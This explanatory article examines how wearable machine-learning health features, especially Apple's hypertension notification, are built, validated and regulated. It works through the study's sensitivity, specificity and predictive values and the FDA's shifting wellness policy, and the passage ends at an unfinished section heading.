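# Reliability and clinical validation of machine-learning models in in-home wearable health monitoring

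## How a wearable at home produces a health result

In-home wearable health monitoring records signals from the body with a device worn during daily life and turns them into information about the wearer's health. The device is usually a smartwatch or wristband, but it can also be a ring, chest strap or adhesive patch. The software that processes the signals now often includes a machine-learning model, a program that gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. *Wearable Devices for Remote Monitoring of Chronic Diseases*, by Tegegne, Niakan Kalhori and colleagues, reviewed 61 studies from 2019 to 2023. Only nine had reached late-stage validation or an evaluation of clinical results, while the other 52 were still building systems or testing whether people could use them. The field therefore has many working devices but less evidence that their results are correct.

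Most watches lack the inflatable upper-arm cuff usually used to measure blood pressure, so anything they report about it has to be inferred from other measurements. Doctors write blood pressure as two numbers in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the systolic pressure when the heart contracts and the diastolic pressure when it relaxes. Under the 2017 American guidelines, home readings that average at least 130 systolic or at least 80 diastolic count as high blood pressure, or hypertension. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) quotes a World Health Organization estimate that 1.4 billion adults aged 30 to 79 had hypertension in 2024. The condition rarely causes symptoms, and about half of the adults who have it do not know they do.

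### From the skin to a signal

A watch can measure the pulse with light, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). A small lamp on the back of the watch shines into the skin, and a detector beside it measures how much light returns. Blood in the arteries absorbs light, as *Optical Biosensors* explains, so the returning light dips each time a heartbeat sends a pulse of blood through the wrist. Plotted over time, the dips form a wave. The heart rate is easy to get by counting the waves.

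Blood pressure is much harder to estimate. Jamieson, Chico and colleagues (2025), in *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health*, note that the PPG wave resembles the pressure wave in an artery but has no units. A model therefore has to infer pressure in mmHg from the shape of the wave. The relation between the wave and the pressure also differs from person to person and drifts within one person over time, according to *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation*.

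The other relevant sensor is the accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes and so detects the arm's movement and position. Its data are used to count steps and to identify when the arm is still enough for a clean PPG recording.

Raw PPG needs cleaning before any model can use it. In the usual routine, described in *Wearables for Telemonitoring in ATTR-Amyloidosis*, the sensor takes 21 to 64 readings a second, and a filter keeps only the variations that repeat between 0.5 and 15 times a second. A resting heart beats about once a second, so the filter keeps the pulse and removes the slow drift from breathing. Software then grades the filtered signal, for example by comparing the pulsing part of the light with the steady part, or by checking how closely each pulse matches a typical one. Noise can make a signal unfit for analysis or produce a wrong measurement, according to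 *Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist*, so discarding recordings is a normal part of the process.

### From the signal to an alert

The Apple Watch's Hypertension Notification Feature is a good case to follow from end to end because Apple (2025) has publicly described its steps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared the feature in September 2025, and the clearance summary, FDA (2025), adds some details.

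1. About every two hours, the watch records 60 seconds of PPG.
2. Software checks the accelerometer data and keeps the segment only if the wearer was sitting still.
3. A deep-learning model (one with many layers of calculation) reduces the segment to a set of features, numbers that summarise the wave.
4. A group of simpler models turns those features into a score for the risk of hypertension.
5. Software discards the scores from sleep, because the models learned from waking data, and averages the rest over 30 days.
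6. If the average passes a fixed threshold, the phone shows a notification that the wearer may have hypertension. Then a new 30-day period starts.

A notification based on 30 days of wear uses at most about four hours of recording. Someone awake for 16 hours a day would provide at most about eight one-minute segments daily, or 240 in total. The true figure must be lower because people are not always still when a measurement is due. Averaging the segments partly cancels chance errors but does not remove an error that goes in the same direction every time.

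The feature does not produce a blood pressure reading, and Apple suggests that anyone who gets a notification log readings from an ordinary cuff.

### How a model learns from labels, and without them

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, or weights. The models in step 4 are linear, which is the simplest kind. Each multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results:

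score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the features of one segment, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. To train the model, engineers give it a recording and a label, which is the answer the model should give, such as the wearer's blood pressure from a cuff. A training program compares the model's output with the label, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats this over many examples. If a feature tends to be larger in people with high cuff readings, its weight goes up.

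The model learns about blood pressure only from those labels, so their source matters. Apple used home cuff readings from over 9,800 people, according to the FDA summary. Engadget's *Google's newest Pixel Watch feature can monitor your blood pressure* reported that Google paired data from its watches and Fitbit bands with laboratory blood tests for a model of insulin resistance, an early sign of diabetes. A Google study of hypertension collected questionnaire answers and gave some participants a 24-hour blood pressure monitor, according to Android Central's *Google is apparently testing hypertension screening on the Pixel Watch*. Questionnaires are far cheaper than monitors, but they record what participants report rather than measure their blood pressure.

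Labels are scarce because someone has to take the cuff readings or draw the blood. PPG recordings accumulate without extra effort, and *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (2026) notes that signals from wearables are almost entirely unlabelled. Developers therefore often train a model in two stages, the first of which uses unlabelled recordings to teach it the general features of the signal. The training tasks in this stage have answers that are already in the data. In one, the model fills in a hidden part of a recording. In another, which *AnyPPG* (2025) describes, the model tells the PPG signals of different people apart. To do well at these tasks, a model has to learn a good deal about the shape and rhythm of a pulse.

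Apple trained the deep-learning model of step 3 in this way, using data from over 86,000 people and no blood pressure information. It used labels only for the small linear models on top, which need fewer examples because they have few weights. This greatly reduces the number of cuff readings needed, but the first stage does not guarantee that the features carry any information about blood pressure. Only a comparison with cuff readings can show whether they do. Apple locked the algorithm after development, so it does not keep learning from the watch's owner.

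### What people monitor at home

The same few sensors serve most purposes.

| Target | Usual sensor | What the sensor picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | PPG in the background; electrocardiogram (ECG) on demand | Timing of the pulses; the heart's electrical signal between the two arms, for about 30 seconds |
| Blood pressure | PPG, sometimes with a cuff for calibration | Shape of the pulse wave |
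| Blood oxygen | PPG with red and infrared light | How much of each colour the blood absorbs |
| Sleep | PPG and accelerometer | Heart rate, its variation, and stillness |
| Movement and falls | Accelerometer, often with a gyroscope | Acceleration and rotation |
| Glucose | Patch with a fine needle | Glucose in the fluid under the skin |

*A Comprehensive Review on Self-Powered Wearable Photonic Sensors* explains that wearables can measure blood oxygen because blood with oxygen and blood without it absorb two colours of light differently. Measuring glucose, by contrast, requires a chemical sensor and a needle, which no watch has.

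A wearable may advertise a health feature that no regulator has reviewed. Jamieson and colleagues compared eight brands and found that all eight reported sleep stages, but only four had FDA clearance to detect atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm. Most of the algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect them.

### A value, an alert or a forecast

Wearables give their results in three forms, and each form calls for its own kind of evidence.

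A measured value is a number with a unit, such as a heart rate of 70 beats a minute. Even a value this simple can come from a machine-learning model. Walker, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel Watch*, describe a watch that uses deep learning to infer heart rate from PPG, based on 10,000 hours of recordings. Researchers test a value by repeatedly taking simultaneous readings from the wearable and a trusted instrument, then reporting how much they differ. Google Research did this for a system that reads heart rate through a phone's front camera and found an average error below 10% against an electrocardiogram, which is less than seven beats a minute at a heart rate of 70.

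Blood pressure values from a watch are at an earlier stage. *Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using Multimodal ECG-PPG Fusion* (2026) reports a model that needs no cuff, but the data came from 40 people and the errors were larger in those with obesity. Mehta (2026), in *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*, reports that Samsung's Galaxy Watch gives a reading on demand but needs monthly calibration against a cuff, while Google's Pixel Watch needs no cuff but gives only a monthly trend. The drift in the relation between PPG and pressure probably explains much of this trade-off. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring*, reports that the FDA has cleared a ring that tracks blood pressure continuously without a cuff or manual calibration.

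An alert gives a yes-or-no result rather than a blood pressure reading, so its accuracy can't be expressed as an error in mmHg. The evidence for it is how many people with the condition got the alert and how many without it did not.

Sarwar (2026), in *The wearable on your wrist can predict blood pressure crisis events*, reports research on predicting episodes of dangerously high blood pressure up to three days ahead. To test such a forecast, researchers have to follow people forward in time and record who has an episode within the stated period. Without a stated period, the forecast could never be proved wrong. If a wearer heeds a correct warning, takes medication and avoids the crisis, the result looks the same as a false alarm.

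Fall prediction has the same evidence problem. *Advancements in Wearable Sensor Technologies for Health Monitoring* (Gu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies, four of which reported high accuracy in predicting falls and loss of mobility, with a score of up to 0.97. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't measure how many false alarms a wearer would get, which depends on where the developer sets the threshold. The review judged real-world testing to be insufficient so far.

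### Counting right and wrong alerts

For the Apple feature the counts are public. Apple enrolled adults with no diagnosis of hypertension, who wore the watch for 30 days and took their blood pressure with a home cuff twice a day. The cuff averages settled who had hypertension. For the 1,863 people with enough data, the result was this:

| | Hypertension by cuff | No hypertension by cuff | Total |
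|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 241 | 99 | 340 |
| No alert | 344 | 1,179 | 1,523 |
| Total | 585 | 1,278 | 1,863 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 241 of 585, or 41.2%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 1,179 of 1,278, or 92.3%. Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the condition, here 585 of 1,863, or 31.4%.

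Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single column of the table, and people often misread them. Cedars-Sinai's patient page *Can a Smartwatch Really Detect Hypertension?* misreads specificity when it states that the watch "was accurate 92% of the time" when it detected hypertension. The 92% is the share of people without hypertension who received no alert. The share of alerts that are correct comes from the top row and changes with prevalence, which depends on who is in the group. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (2026) puts prevalence at 45% for people aged 60 or older.

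The threshold in step 6 sets the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. A lower threshold would have caught some of the 344 people the feature missed, but added to the 99 false alarms. Apple deliberately chose a high specificity, which is defensible for software used by a very large number of people. A developer with other priorities could publish quite different figures from the same model.

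### What changes outside the clinic

To clear the Apple feature, the FDA compared it with an existing product, Viz HCM, which checks electrocardiograms for a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Clinicians use Viz HCM in a clinic or hospital, on recordings from a 12-lead machine. Members of the public use the Apple feature at home, and the watch records in the background.

A wearable used at home has no trained operator to check that the strap is snug or repeat a bad recording. Apple ran eight studies of how people understand the set-up screens and the notification, which is about as close as a consumer product comes to training its users.

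Conditions at home are also uncontrolled. *A Novel Cluster-Based Approach for PPG Signal Preprocessing* lists movement, changing sensor pressure on the skin, sensor shifts, and stray light as problems, all of them milder or absent in a laboratory. Keeping only the data from when the wearer sits still removes some of these problems, but the result then describes the wearer only when awake and seated, not during exercise or sleep.

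The user decides when to wear the device. Apple told its study participants to wear the watch for at least 12 hours a day, and the main analysis required at least 15 days of usable data. That analysis still left out 366 of the 2,229 people who enrolled, because of missing data or serious departures from the study's rules. Ordinary owners get no such instructions. If the watch collects too little data, the phone shows no notification, just as when the score is low.

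## What it means for a model to be validated

Companies that sell wearables often call their health features validated, but the word has several meanings. According to *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine*, drug companies may use it for compliance with good-practice rules in laboratories and factories, while others mean that a product meets its specification, and still others that its measurements are good. A truthful claim that a watch is validated can therefore have no bearing on whether it detects high blood pressure.

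The Digital Medicine Society, a US non-profit, has tried to standardise the vocabulary. *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) divided the evidence into the three parts named in its title. *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability* (Bakker, Barge and colleagues, 2025) added usability as a fourth.

| Test | Question | Who usually runs it | What counts as passing |
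|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the sensor record the physical signal correctly? | The hardware maker, on a bench | Accuracy and precision within limits that the maker fixed in advance |
| Analytical validation | Does the algorithm turn the signal into the right measurement? | Whoever wrote the algorithm, with human volunteers | Agreement with a reference standard, within limits fixed in advance |
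| Clinical validation | Does the measurement identify or predict the health state claimed, in the people it is for? | The sponsor of a clinical trial or, for a consumer feature, the company | Performance that is acceptable for the stated use |
| Usability validation | Can the intended users operate the device well enough to yield good data? | The developer before sale; afterwards, the hospital or trial sponsor that adopts it | Pass marks fixed in advance, with every group of users in the test |

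### What each test involves

Verification is done on a bench, without anyone wearing the sensor. For an accelerometer, an engineer uses a bench that shakes with a known acceleration and compares the readings with the true values. Goldsack and colleagues want this comparison repeated for one sensor over time and across many sensors, because a buyer can't rely on one good sample if the next hundred units differ from it. The test also covers firmware, the built-in code that alters the signal before any other software receives it. For PPG, the bench would need a light of known strength.

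Analytical validation compares readings taken simultaneously by the watch and a trusted instrument on people wearing the watch. For blood pressure, the trusted instrument is normally some kind of cuff, and the choice of cuff and measurement schedule can change the result. As in verification, the company usually tests its own algorithm. This makes it more important to set the pass criteria in advance, because a company that chooses them after seeing the data can always pass.

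Clinical validation tests what a device's measurements show about a person's health. Researchers test the device on people with and without the condition, drawn from the population the maker intends it for. Goldsack and colleagues require that the device "acceptably" identify, measure or predict the condition, but they set no threshold because what is acceptable depends on the use. Apple's notification feature missed more than half of the people with hypertension in Apple's own study. A company can defend that miss rate for a background alert that requires no effort from the wearer, but not for a test meant to rule out hypertension.

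Usability validation is the most recent addition, and Bakker and colleagues describe it in four steps. The developer first writes down who will use the product, where and how, and then lists the mistakes users could make and the harm each could cause. Next, the developer tests prototypes on small groups, sometimes five people or fewer at the start, and fixes problems after each round. Finally, representative users try the finished product with no more help from study staff than a customer would get.

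Two of their examples show what this can catch. In a study of Parkinson's disease, the tremor data of half the participants never reached the researchers because a device permission had been accidentally switched off. One recalled glucose meter could change its units while the owner was putting in a battery, and the two units differ by a factor of 18. Both problems could occur even with an excellent sensor and algorithm.

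Bakker and colleagues make the hospital or research sponsor responsible for checking a product that is already on the market, but someone who buys a watch in a shop has no one to do this for them. Regulated medical devices have to meet usability rules and wellness products do not, so much of what people wear at home has been tested only by its developer.

### What the four tests leave out

Clinical utility is whether using the device improves anyone's health or care. A watch could pass all four tests and still do no good, for instance if the people it alerts never take a cuff reading. The literature has not always distinguished clinical utility from usability. Goldsack and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers typically evaluate clinical utility through usability testing. Bakker and colleagues separated the two in 2025 because clinical utility concerns real-world health outcomes after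 a product reaches the market, while a developer can test usability long before then.

Clearance is a regulator's decision rather than a kind of evidence. In its letter to Apple, the FDA found the hypertension feature substantially equivalent, for the uses Apple had listed, to a product already on the market, which allowed Apple to sell it. The FDA had Apple's clinical study when it made this decision, so clearance and clinical validation overlap in this case. But a model can be clinically validated without clearance, for example by a university team whose model no company submits to a regulator. Regulators can also clear a device without proof that it improves patients' health.

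Clearance also applies only to a specific feature of a watch. Shi (2025), a Google product manager, announced that the FDA had cleared Loss of Pulse Detection, starting with the Pixel Watch 3. The same watch now runs Google's Blood Pressure Trends, which has no clearance. One country's decision also does not carry over to another. Japan's regulator ran its own review of Apple's feature and approved it on 5 November 2025, according to PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026).

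### An accurate counter and an unexplained score

Even a step counter that counts perfectly may predict nothing about the wearer's health. Movement displaces a tiny weight inside the accelerometer, which changes an electrical property. The chip converts that change into numbers, and software converts the numbers into steps (Goldsack et al.). Engineers can verify the sensor on a shaking bench and validate the count analytically by having someone watch the wearer and count steps aloud.

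Whether the counter passes clinical validation depends on what its maker claims. If the maker claims only that it counts steps, there is nothing to test clinically, because the claim names no health state. But a maker that claims a falling count warns of worsening heart failure has to show this in people with heart failure, and this counter would fail that test even though its step counts are just as accurate.

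A step count can also have clinical meaning without predicting disease. Goldsack and colleagues include physical function among the things a device may measure, and a surgeon might want to know how much a patient walks after a hip replacement. Validating the counter for this use would require testing it on patients who shuffle or lean on a frame, because even a counter that is perfect in healthy volunteers may miscount these patients' steps.

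The reverse case is a score that predicts illness without measuring any known quantity. Google's WavesFM comes close to this. Thng (2026), in *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features*, names it as the model underlying Blood Pressure Trends. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WavesFM*, trained it on the usual label-free tasks. It first learned to distinguish people using 15-second windows of PPG and accelerometer data from about 324,000 people, then to fill in the hidden seven-eighths of week-long sequences from about 10,000 people.

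The result is a list of numbers that describes a person's week. Small models trained on labels then use the list to answer specific questions. Cao and colleagues tested 58 such questions, covering health conditions, medication, lifestyle and demographics.

No instrument measures what the list contains, so there is no reference standard to compare the score with, and analytical validation can establish little. A developer can check that the score is stable, for example that one person gets much the same result in two ordinary weeks. *Women's Health Wearables*, a 2026 review, presents V3 as three questions to ask in order: whether the device captures the signal, whether the algorithm derives the intended measure, and whether the measure means anything in the intended population. For a score like this one, the second question has almost no content. V3 still applies, because Goldsack and colleagues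 expressly include measures whose biology nobody yet understands, but the case for the score then depends almost entirely on clinical validation.

When a blood pressure estimate is wrong, an engineer can compare it with a cuff reading to find out by how much and in whom. A faulty risk score has no such intermediate value to check. A score could also appear to detect hypertension by mainly recognising older people, because hypertension becomes more common with age. Such a score could do well in a study of all ages but would add little for wearers, who already know how old they are. This is possible for WavesFM, though not established, because the model learns partly by telling people apart and its descriptions carry demographic information. Researchers could rule it out by comparing the score with a simple model that uses only age, sex and weight.

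Apple's notification works on the same principle, since the score behind it has no unit either.

### Three claims about blood pressure from a wrist

What a study has to prove depends on the product's intended use, which is the claim about what it does, for whom, where, when and how. Bakker and colleagues give the example of a home sleep test that its maker designed for a single night. Researchers who want to use it for seven nights in a row would probably need new usability evidence, even though the device is the same and a regulator has reviewed it.

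Three companies now sell features that concern blood pressure, use light at the wrist and differ mainly in what they claim.

| | Apple | WHOOP | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Hypertension Notification Feature | Blood Pressure Insights | Blood Pressure Trends |
| What the wearer gets | A notification of possible hypertension, after 30 days of data | An estimated systolic and diastolic pressure each morning | A monthly summary |
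| Cuff calibration | None | Once, at set-up | None |
| Stated purpose | To notify people with no diagnosis that they may have hypertension | Wellness and athletic performance | General wellness and information |
| US status | Cleared in September 2025 | Not cleared; warning letter in July 2025, closed in June 2026 | Not cleared |

Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025) limits the feature to people aged 22 or over who have never been diagnosed with hypertension and are not pregnant. Apple has validated the feature, but that validation doesn't cover someone who takes blood pressure tablets and wants to know whether they work. That person can't conclude anything from the absence of a notification.

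WHOOP's fitness wristbands have a feature that estimates blood pressure during sleep from heart rate, heart rate variation and blood flow patterns, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. The company reports that it trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and then validated the results against clinical readings. On 14 July 2025 the FDA nevertheless told WHOOP that it was selling a medical device without authorisation.

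WHOOP argued that its blood pressure feature was wellness software. A 2016 US law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA rejected this defence in its warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), because a company's disclaimers do not settle a product's intended use. The FDA infers intended use from what the company states, how it designed the product and how it distributes it. WHOOP had advertised "medical-grade" insights, its app showed the estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge that marked out a target range, and some customers were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. Most importantly, the FDA held that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure.

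The FDA also described how inaccurate readings could cause harm. Someone with hypertension gets falsely low readings at home and feels reassured. A doctor who knows about those readings then measures high blood pressure and attributes it to anxiety about the visit, known as white coat hypertension. The patient is treated late or not at all, often without symptoms that would reveal the error.

WHOOP stood by its accuracy figures, and SGB Media reports that the FDA had not questioned them. But WHOOP had very little evidence for the use it claimed, which was to show members how blood pressure affects their performance. Even a perfect match with a cuff would not have supported that use. The FDA quoted an article in which WHOOP itself conceded that these effects "are not well understood or widely studied".

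Lawyers criticized the FDA's approach, which Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called aggressive in *Blood Pressure Rising*. But a legal route to market did exist. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025) records that the FDA had cleared a first wearable blood pressure monitor only days before it wrote to WHOOP.

### How the US rules changed

Apple got FDA clearance for its hypertension detector on Thursday 11 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Watch Hypertension Detector Coming Next Week After FDA Nod* (2025). Five days later, in *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025), the FDA advised people to avoid any unauthorised watch or ring marketed as measuring blood pressure. It listed missed changes in blood pressure, needless treatment after false alerts and wrong changes of medication among the risks. It added that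 such devices fall outside its policy for general wellness products because they are neither solely for wellness nor low risk.

Less than four months later that policy changed. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January, replaced a version from 2019. It now allows for wearables that use light or another non-invasive method to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or similar values. The FDA may treat one as a general wellness product if the company intends the output solely for wellness and the product meets six conditions:

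1. It does not pierce the skin and is not an implant.
2. It involves no technology that could endanger the user or others without specific regulatory controls.
3. Its purpose is not to diagnose, cure, mitigate, prevent or treat a disease or condition.
4. Its purpose is not to substitute for a device that the FDA has authorised, cleared or approved.
5. It has no claims, functions or outputs that prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management.
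6. It shows no values that mimic those used clinically, unless validation shows that they reflect those values. The FDA gives manufacturer testing and peer-reviewed clinical literature as examples of validation.

One of the FDA's examples is a wristband that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, using PPG for the last two. The FDA accepts it as a wellness product, provided the blood pressure values are validated. This example almost matches the product in the WHOOP letter.

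In V3 terms, condition 6 calls for analytical validation, because the product's number has to reflect the clinical number. It does not call for clinical validation, which would hardly make sense for a product that is not allowed to claim to detect anything. The FDA sets no error limit, minimum number of participants or reference standard. Testing by the manufacturer can be enough, and the manufacturer does not have to send the results to anyone. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* also notes that the guidance leaves open how much validation is sufficient. The FDA adds that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

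Other passages limit what a wellness product may tell its user. It may not mention diagnostic thresholds or claim clinical accuracy, and the claim "medical grade", which is close to WHOOP's old wording, now disqualifies a product. It may suggest that a professional evaluation could be helpful when a result falls outside the wellness range, but in doing so it may not name a disease or call the result abnormal.

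Oddly, a cleared product may warn its owner of possible hypertension, as Apple's does without showing a number, while an uncleared product may show 142 over 91 but may not tell its owner that this is high. Anyone can look up the threshold in seconds, so the rule restricts what the company says much more than what the wearer concludes.

WHOOP was the first to benefit, when the FDA closed its case in a letter of 17 June, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The agency wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified". It mentioned changes to the product and its labelling but did not describe them, and it limited the decision to the modified version. The FDA has still not cleared the feature or reported any judgment of its accuracy.

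Google's feature arrived under the new policy. Weaver (2026), in *Our new health and safety tools are live*, announced it for Pixel Watch users on 24 September. Google's small print classes it as a general wellness feature without FDA clearance. Thng writes that the feature is not a prescreener for hypertension, should not be used as a basis for changing medication and is unsuitable in pregnancy. In the same post, Thng credits every feature in the suite with "thoughtful clinical validation". Under the V3 definition, clinical validation means showing that a measurement identifies a health state. That claim is hard to reconcile with the statement that the feature is not a prescreener for hypertension. Despite the disclaimer, Mehta's news headline described the watch as flagging readers' risk of hypertension.

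It is also unclear how much condition 6 requires of Google, because it applies to values that mimic clinical ones. A monthly trend that shows a direction but no figure in mmHg might fall outside it, and then the policy would not require the trend to be validated.

In the same week, the FDA withdrew its December 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software that acts as a medical device. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) and Fitzgerald's *FDA updates broaden wellness and clinical decision support software devices under enforcement* (2026) date the withdrawal to 7 January, while Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) dates it to 6 January. The 2017 guidance already separated analytical from clinical validation, and Goldsack and colleagues drew their definitions from it, among other documents. Companies that seek clearance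 still have to supply evidence, but they have lost an official description of what good evidence for software looks like. In *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered*, techinhsr complained that the FDA had offered no press release, comment period or replacement, and that a few months later the agency was asking the industry what guidance would be useful for digital health technology in clinical trials.

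### Access against unchecked numbers

One argument for the new policy is access. WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, argued that people should have "safe, science-backed wellness information" about their own health. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wanted every American in a wearable within four years, and FDA Law Blog's *HHS Divided* (2025) pointed out that the FDA's warnings fitted poorly with that goal. Sheppard Mullin expects the changes to bring products to market faster and at lower cost, and quotes the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, on the need to move "at Silicon Valley speed". The policy may also have a medical benefit, since even a crude signal might prompt some of the many people with undiagnosed hypertension to check their blood pressure with a cuff.

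The FDA's own reasoning from 2025 weighs against this. Between September and January, the agency changed its view of which products deserve its attention, but nothing about falsely low readings changed. The disagreement is about whether wearers treat a blood pressure figure as wellness information once a company has told them to, and the evidence is thin but mostly suggests that they don't. The FDA had found WHOOP customers tracking their hypertension despite the disclaimers. *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* (Boxall, 2026) cites a poll of 2,000 British adults in which 60% had at some point looked at data from a wearable and not understood it, and 28% had consulted a medical professional. Boxall, a technology journalist, also describes his own experience, though one person's month is weak evidence either way. The doctors, nurses and paramedics he showed his readings to all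 dismissed them as unreliable, but he says the data prompted him to make the appointment, which found nothing wrong.

In *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects companies that paid for clinical studies to watch for newcomers that make similar claims without FDA review. It adds that companies remain liable for malfunctions and misread results whether or not the FDA is involved.

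The access argument supports a prompt to take a cuff reading much better than it supports a figure in mmHg. Responding to a mistaken prompt takes a few minutes with a cuff, but a mistaken figure can persuade someone not to take a reading at all, which is the harm the FDA described to WHOOP. A company can currently satisfy condition 6 with a study that no outsider ever reads. Requiring companies to publish that testing would answer much of the objection without bringing back clearance.

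### The European Union

The EU also starts from the manufacturer's claim. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that the manufacturer intends for the diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or prognosis of disease, but not software for lifestyle and well-being. A device needs a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the device meets EU law. For most diagnostic software, an independent body must check the evidence first. EU guidance from 2020 on the clinical evaluation of medical software has much the same structure as the text the FDA withdrew.

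Regulatory approval in Europe does not carry over to the United States, or vice versa. Google's Breathing Emergency Detection, which calls for help when blood oxygen falls dangerously low, has a CE mark and is available only in certain European countries. The FDA has neither cleared nor evaluated it.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI systems, which can include medical software. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

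## What a validation result tells the person who gets an alert

Apple's study of its hypertension feature measured how often the watch alerts people who have hypertension and how often it alerts people who don't. Someone who gets an alert wants to know how likely they are to have hypertension. That depends on those two rates and on how likely they were to have it before the alert, which varies widely between wearers.

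### What Apple's study measured

Apple ran its 30-day study of 2,229 undiagnosed adults remotely. Participants measured their blood pressure at home with an OMRON Evolv, an ordinary upper-arm cuff, and Apple used each person's 30-day average to assign them a category from the 2017 American guidelines. A 24-hour cuff might have put some of them in a different category.

Some participants had no known risk factors for hypertension. Apple recruited others because earlier blood pressure readings or other factors put them at risk. Apple does not report how many people were in each group.

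For the 1,863 people with enough usable data, the results by category were:

| Category by home cuff | 30-day average (mmHg) | People | Alerts | Share who got an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Below 120 and below 80 | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated | 120 to 129 and below 80 | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 130 to 134 or 80 to 84 | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension | At least 135 or at least 85 | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

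Alerts become more common at every step up in blood pressure. The overall sensitivity of 41.2% is an average of 29.6% for stage 1 and 53.7% for stage 2, so it would have been different if the study had included another mix of the two stages.

Of the 99 false alarms, 53 went to people with elevated pressure, which Apple reasonably cites in the feature's favour. With the cut-off at 130, an alert counts as false for someone who averages 129 and correct for someone who averages 131, though the two are in nearly the same health. But the watch gave no alert to 130 of the 281 people with stage 2 hypertension, who run the highest risk of heart attack and stroke.

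The clearance summary, FDA (2025), reports that the feature exceeded preset performance goals but does not give the goals. It gives 95% confidence intervals of 37.2% to 45.3% for sensitivity and 90.6% to 93.7% for specificity. These intervals show how much the results might vary by chance in another sample of similar people. They do not account for differences between the participants and the people who buy the watch, or for the 366 participants left out of the analysis.

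In *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, Folmsbee, a primary care provider in Chicago, complained that Apple's paper lacks details a journal would expect, including where the participants came from, whether they took their cuff readings correctly and whether they knew about their alerts. Apple says the algorithm processed the data after the watch had collected it, so an alert probably could not have changed anyone's behaviour during the study. Careless cuff readings are also unlikely to have made the feature look better than it is, because random errors in the reference put people in the wrong category, which usually makes a model look worse. Where the participants came from matters most to anyone who wants to apply the results to themselves, but nobody outside Apple can check it.

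The figures describe the version the FDA cleared in September 2025. Christoffel (2026) reported in *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better* that a software update might improve the feature.

### From error rates to a probability

The positive predictive value is the share of people with an alert who have the condition. In Apple's study, 241 of the 340 people who got an alert had hypertension, or 70.9%. The negative predictive value is the share of people without an alert who do not have the condition. Of the 1,523 people who got no alert, 1,179 (77.4%) did not have hypertension, and the other 22.6% did.

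Before the 30 days, a participant picked at random had a 31.4% chance of having hypertension. An alert raised that chance by 39.5 percentage points, to 70.9%, while no alert lowered it by only 8.8 points, to 22.6%.

Both predictive values hold only for a group with the same prevalence as Apple's. To carry the result over to another group, statisticians use likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio compares how often a result occurs in people with the condition and in people without it:

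positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.412 / 0.077 = 5.35

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.588 / 0.923 = 0.64

An alert is 5.35 times as common among people with hypertension as among people without it. (The raw counts give 5.32; the difference is due to rounding.) Getting no alert is 0.64 times as common among people with hypertension as among people without it. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result carries no information, and 0.64 is not very far from 1. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) describes these ratios as moderate evidence for ruling hypertension in and weak evidence for ruling it out.

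The ratios work on odds rather than on probabilities. Odds are the number of people with the condition for each person without it, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Suppose that a proportion p of a group has hypertension. The watch correctly alerts p × sensitivity of the group and falsely alerts (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the correct alerts by the false ones gives

odds after an alert = p / (1 − p) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

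The first fraction is the odds before the alert, and the second is the positive likelihood ratio. Their product is the odds after the alert. Dividing those odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability. The same steps with the negative likelihood ratio, 0.64, give the probability after no alert.

### The same alert at 25 and at 65

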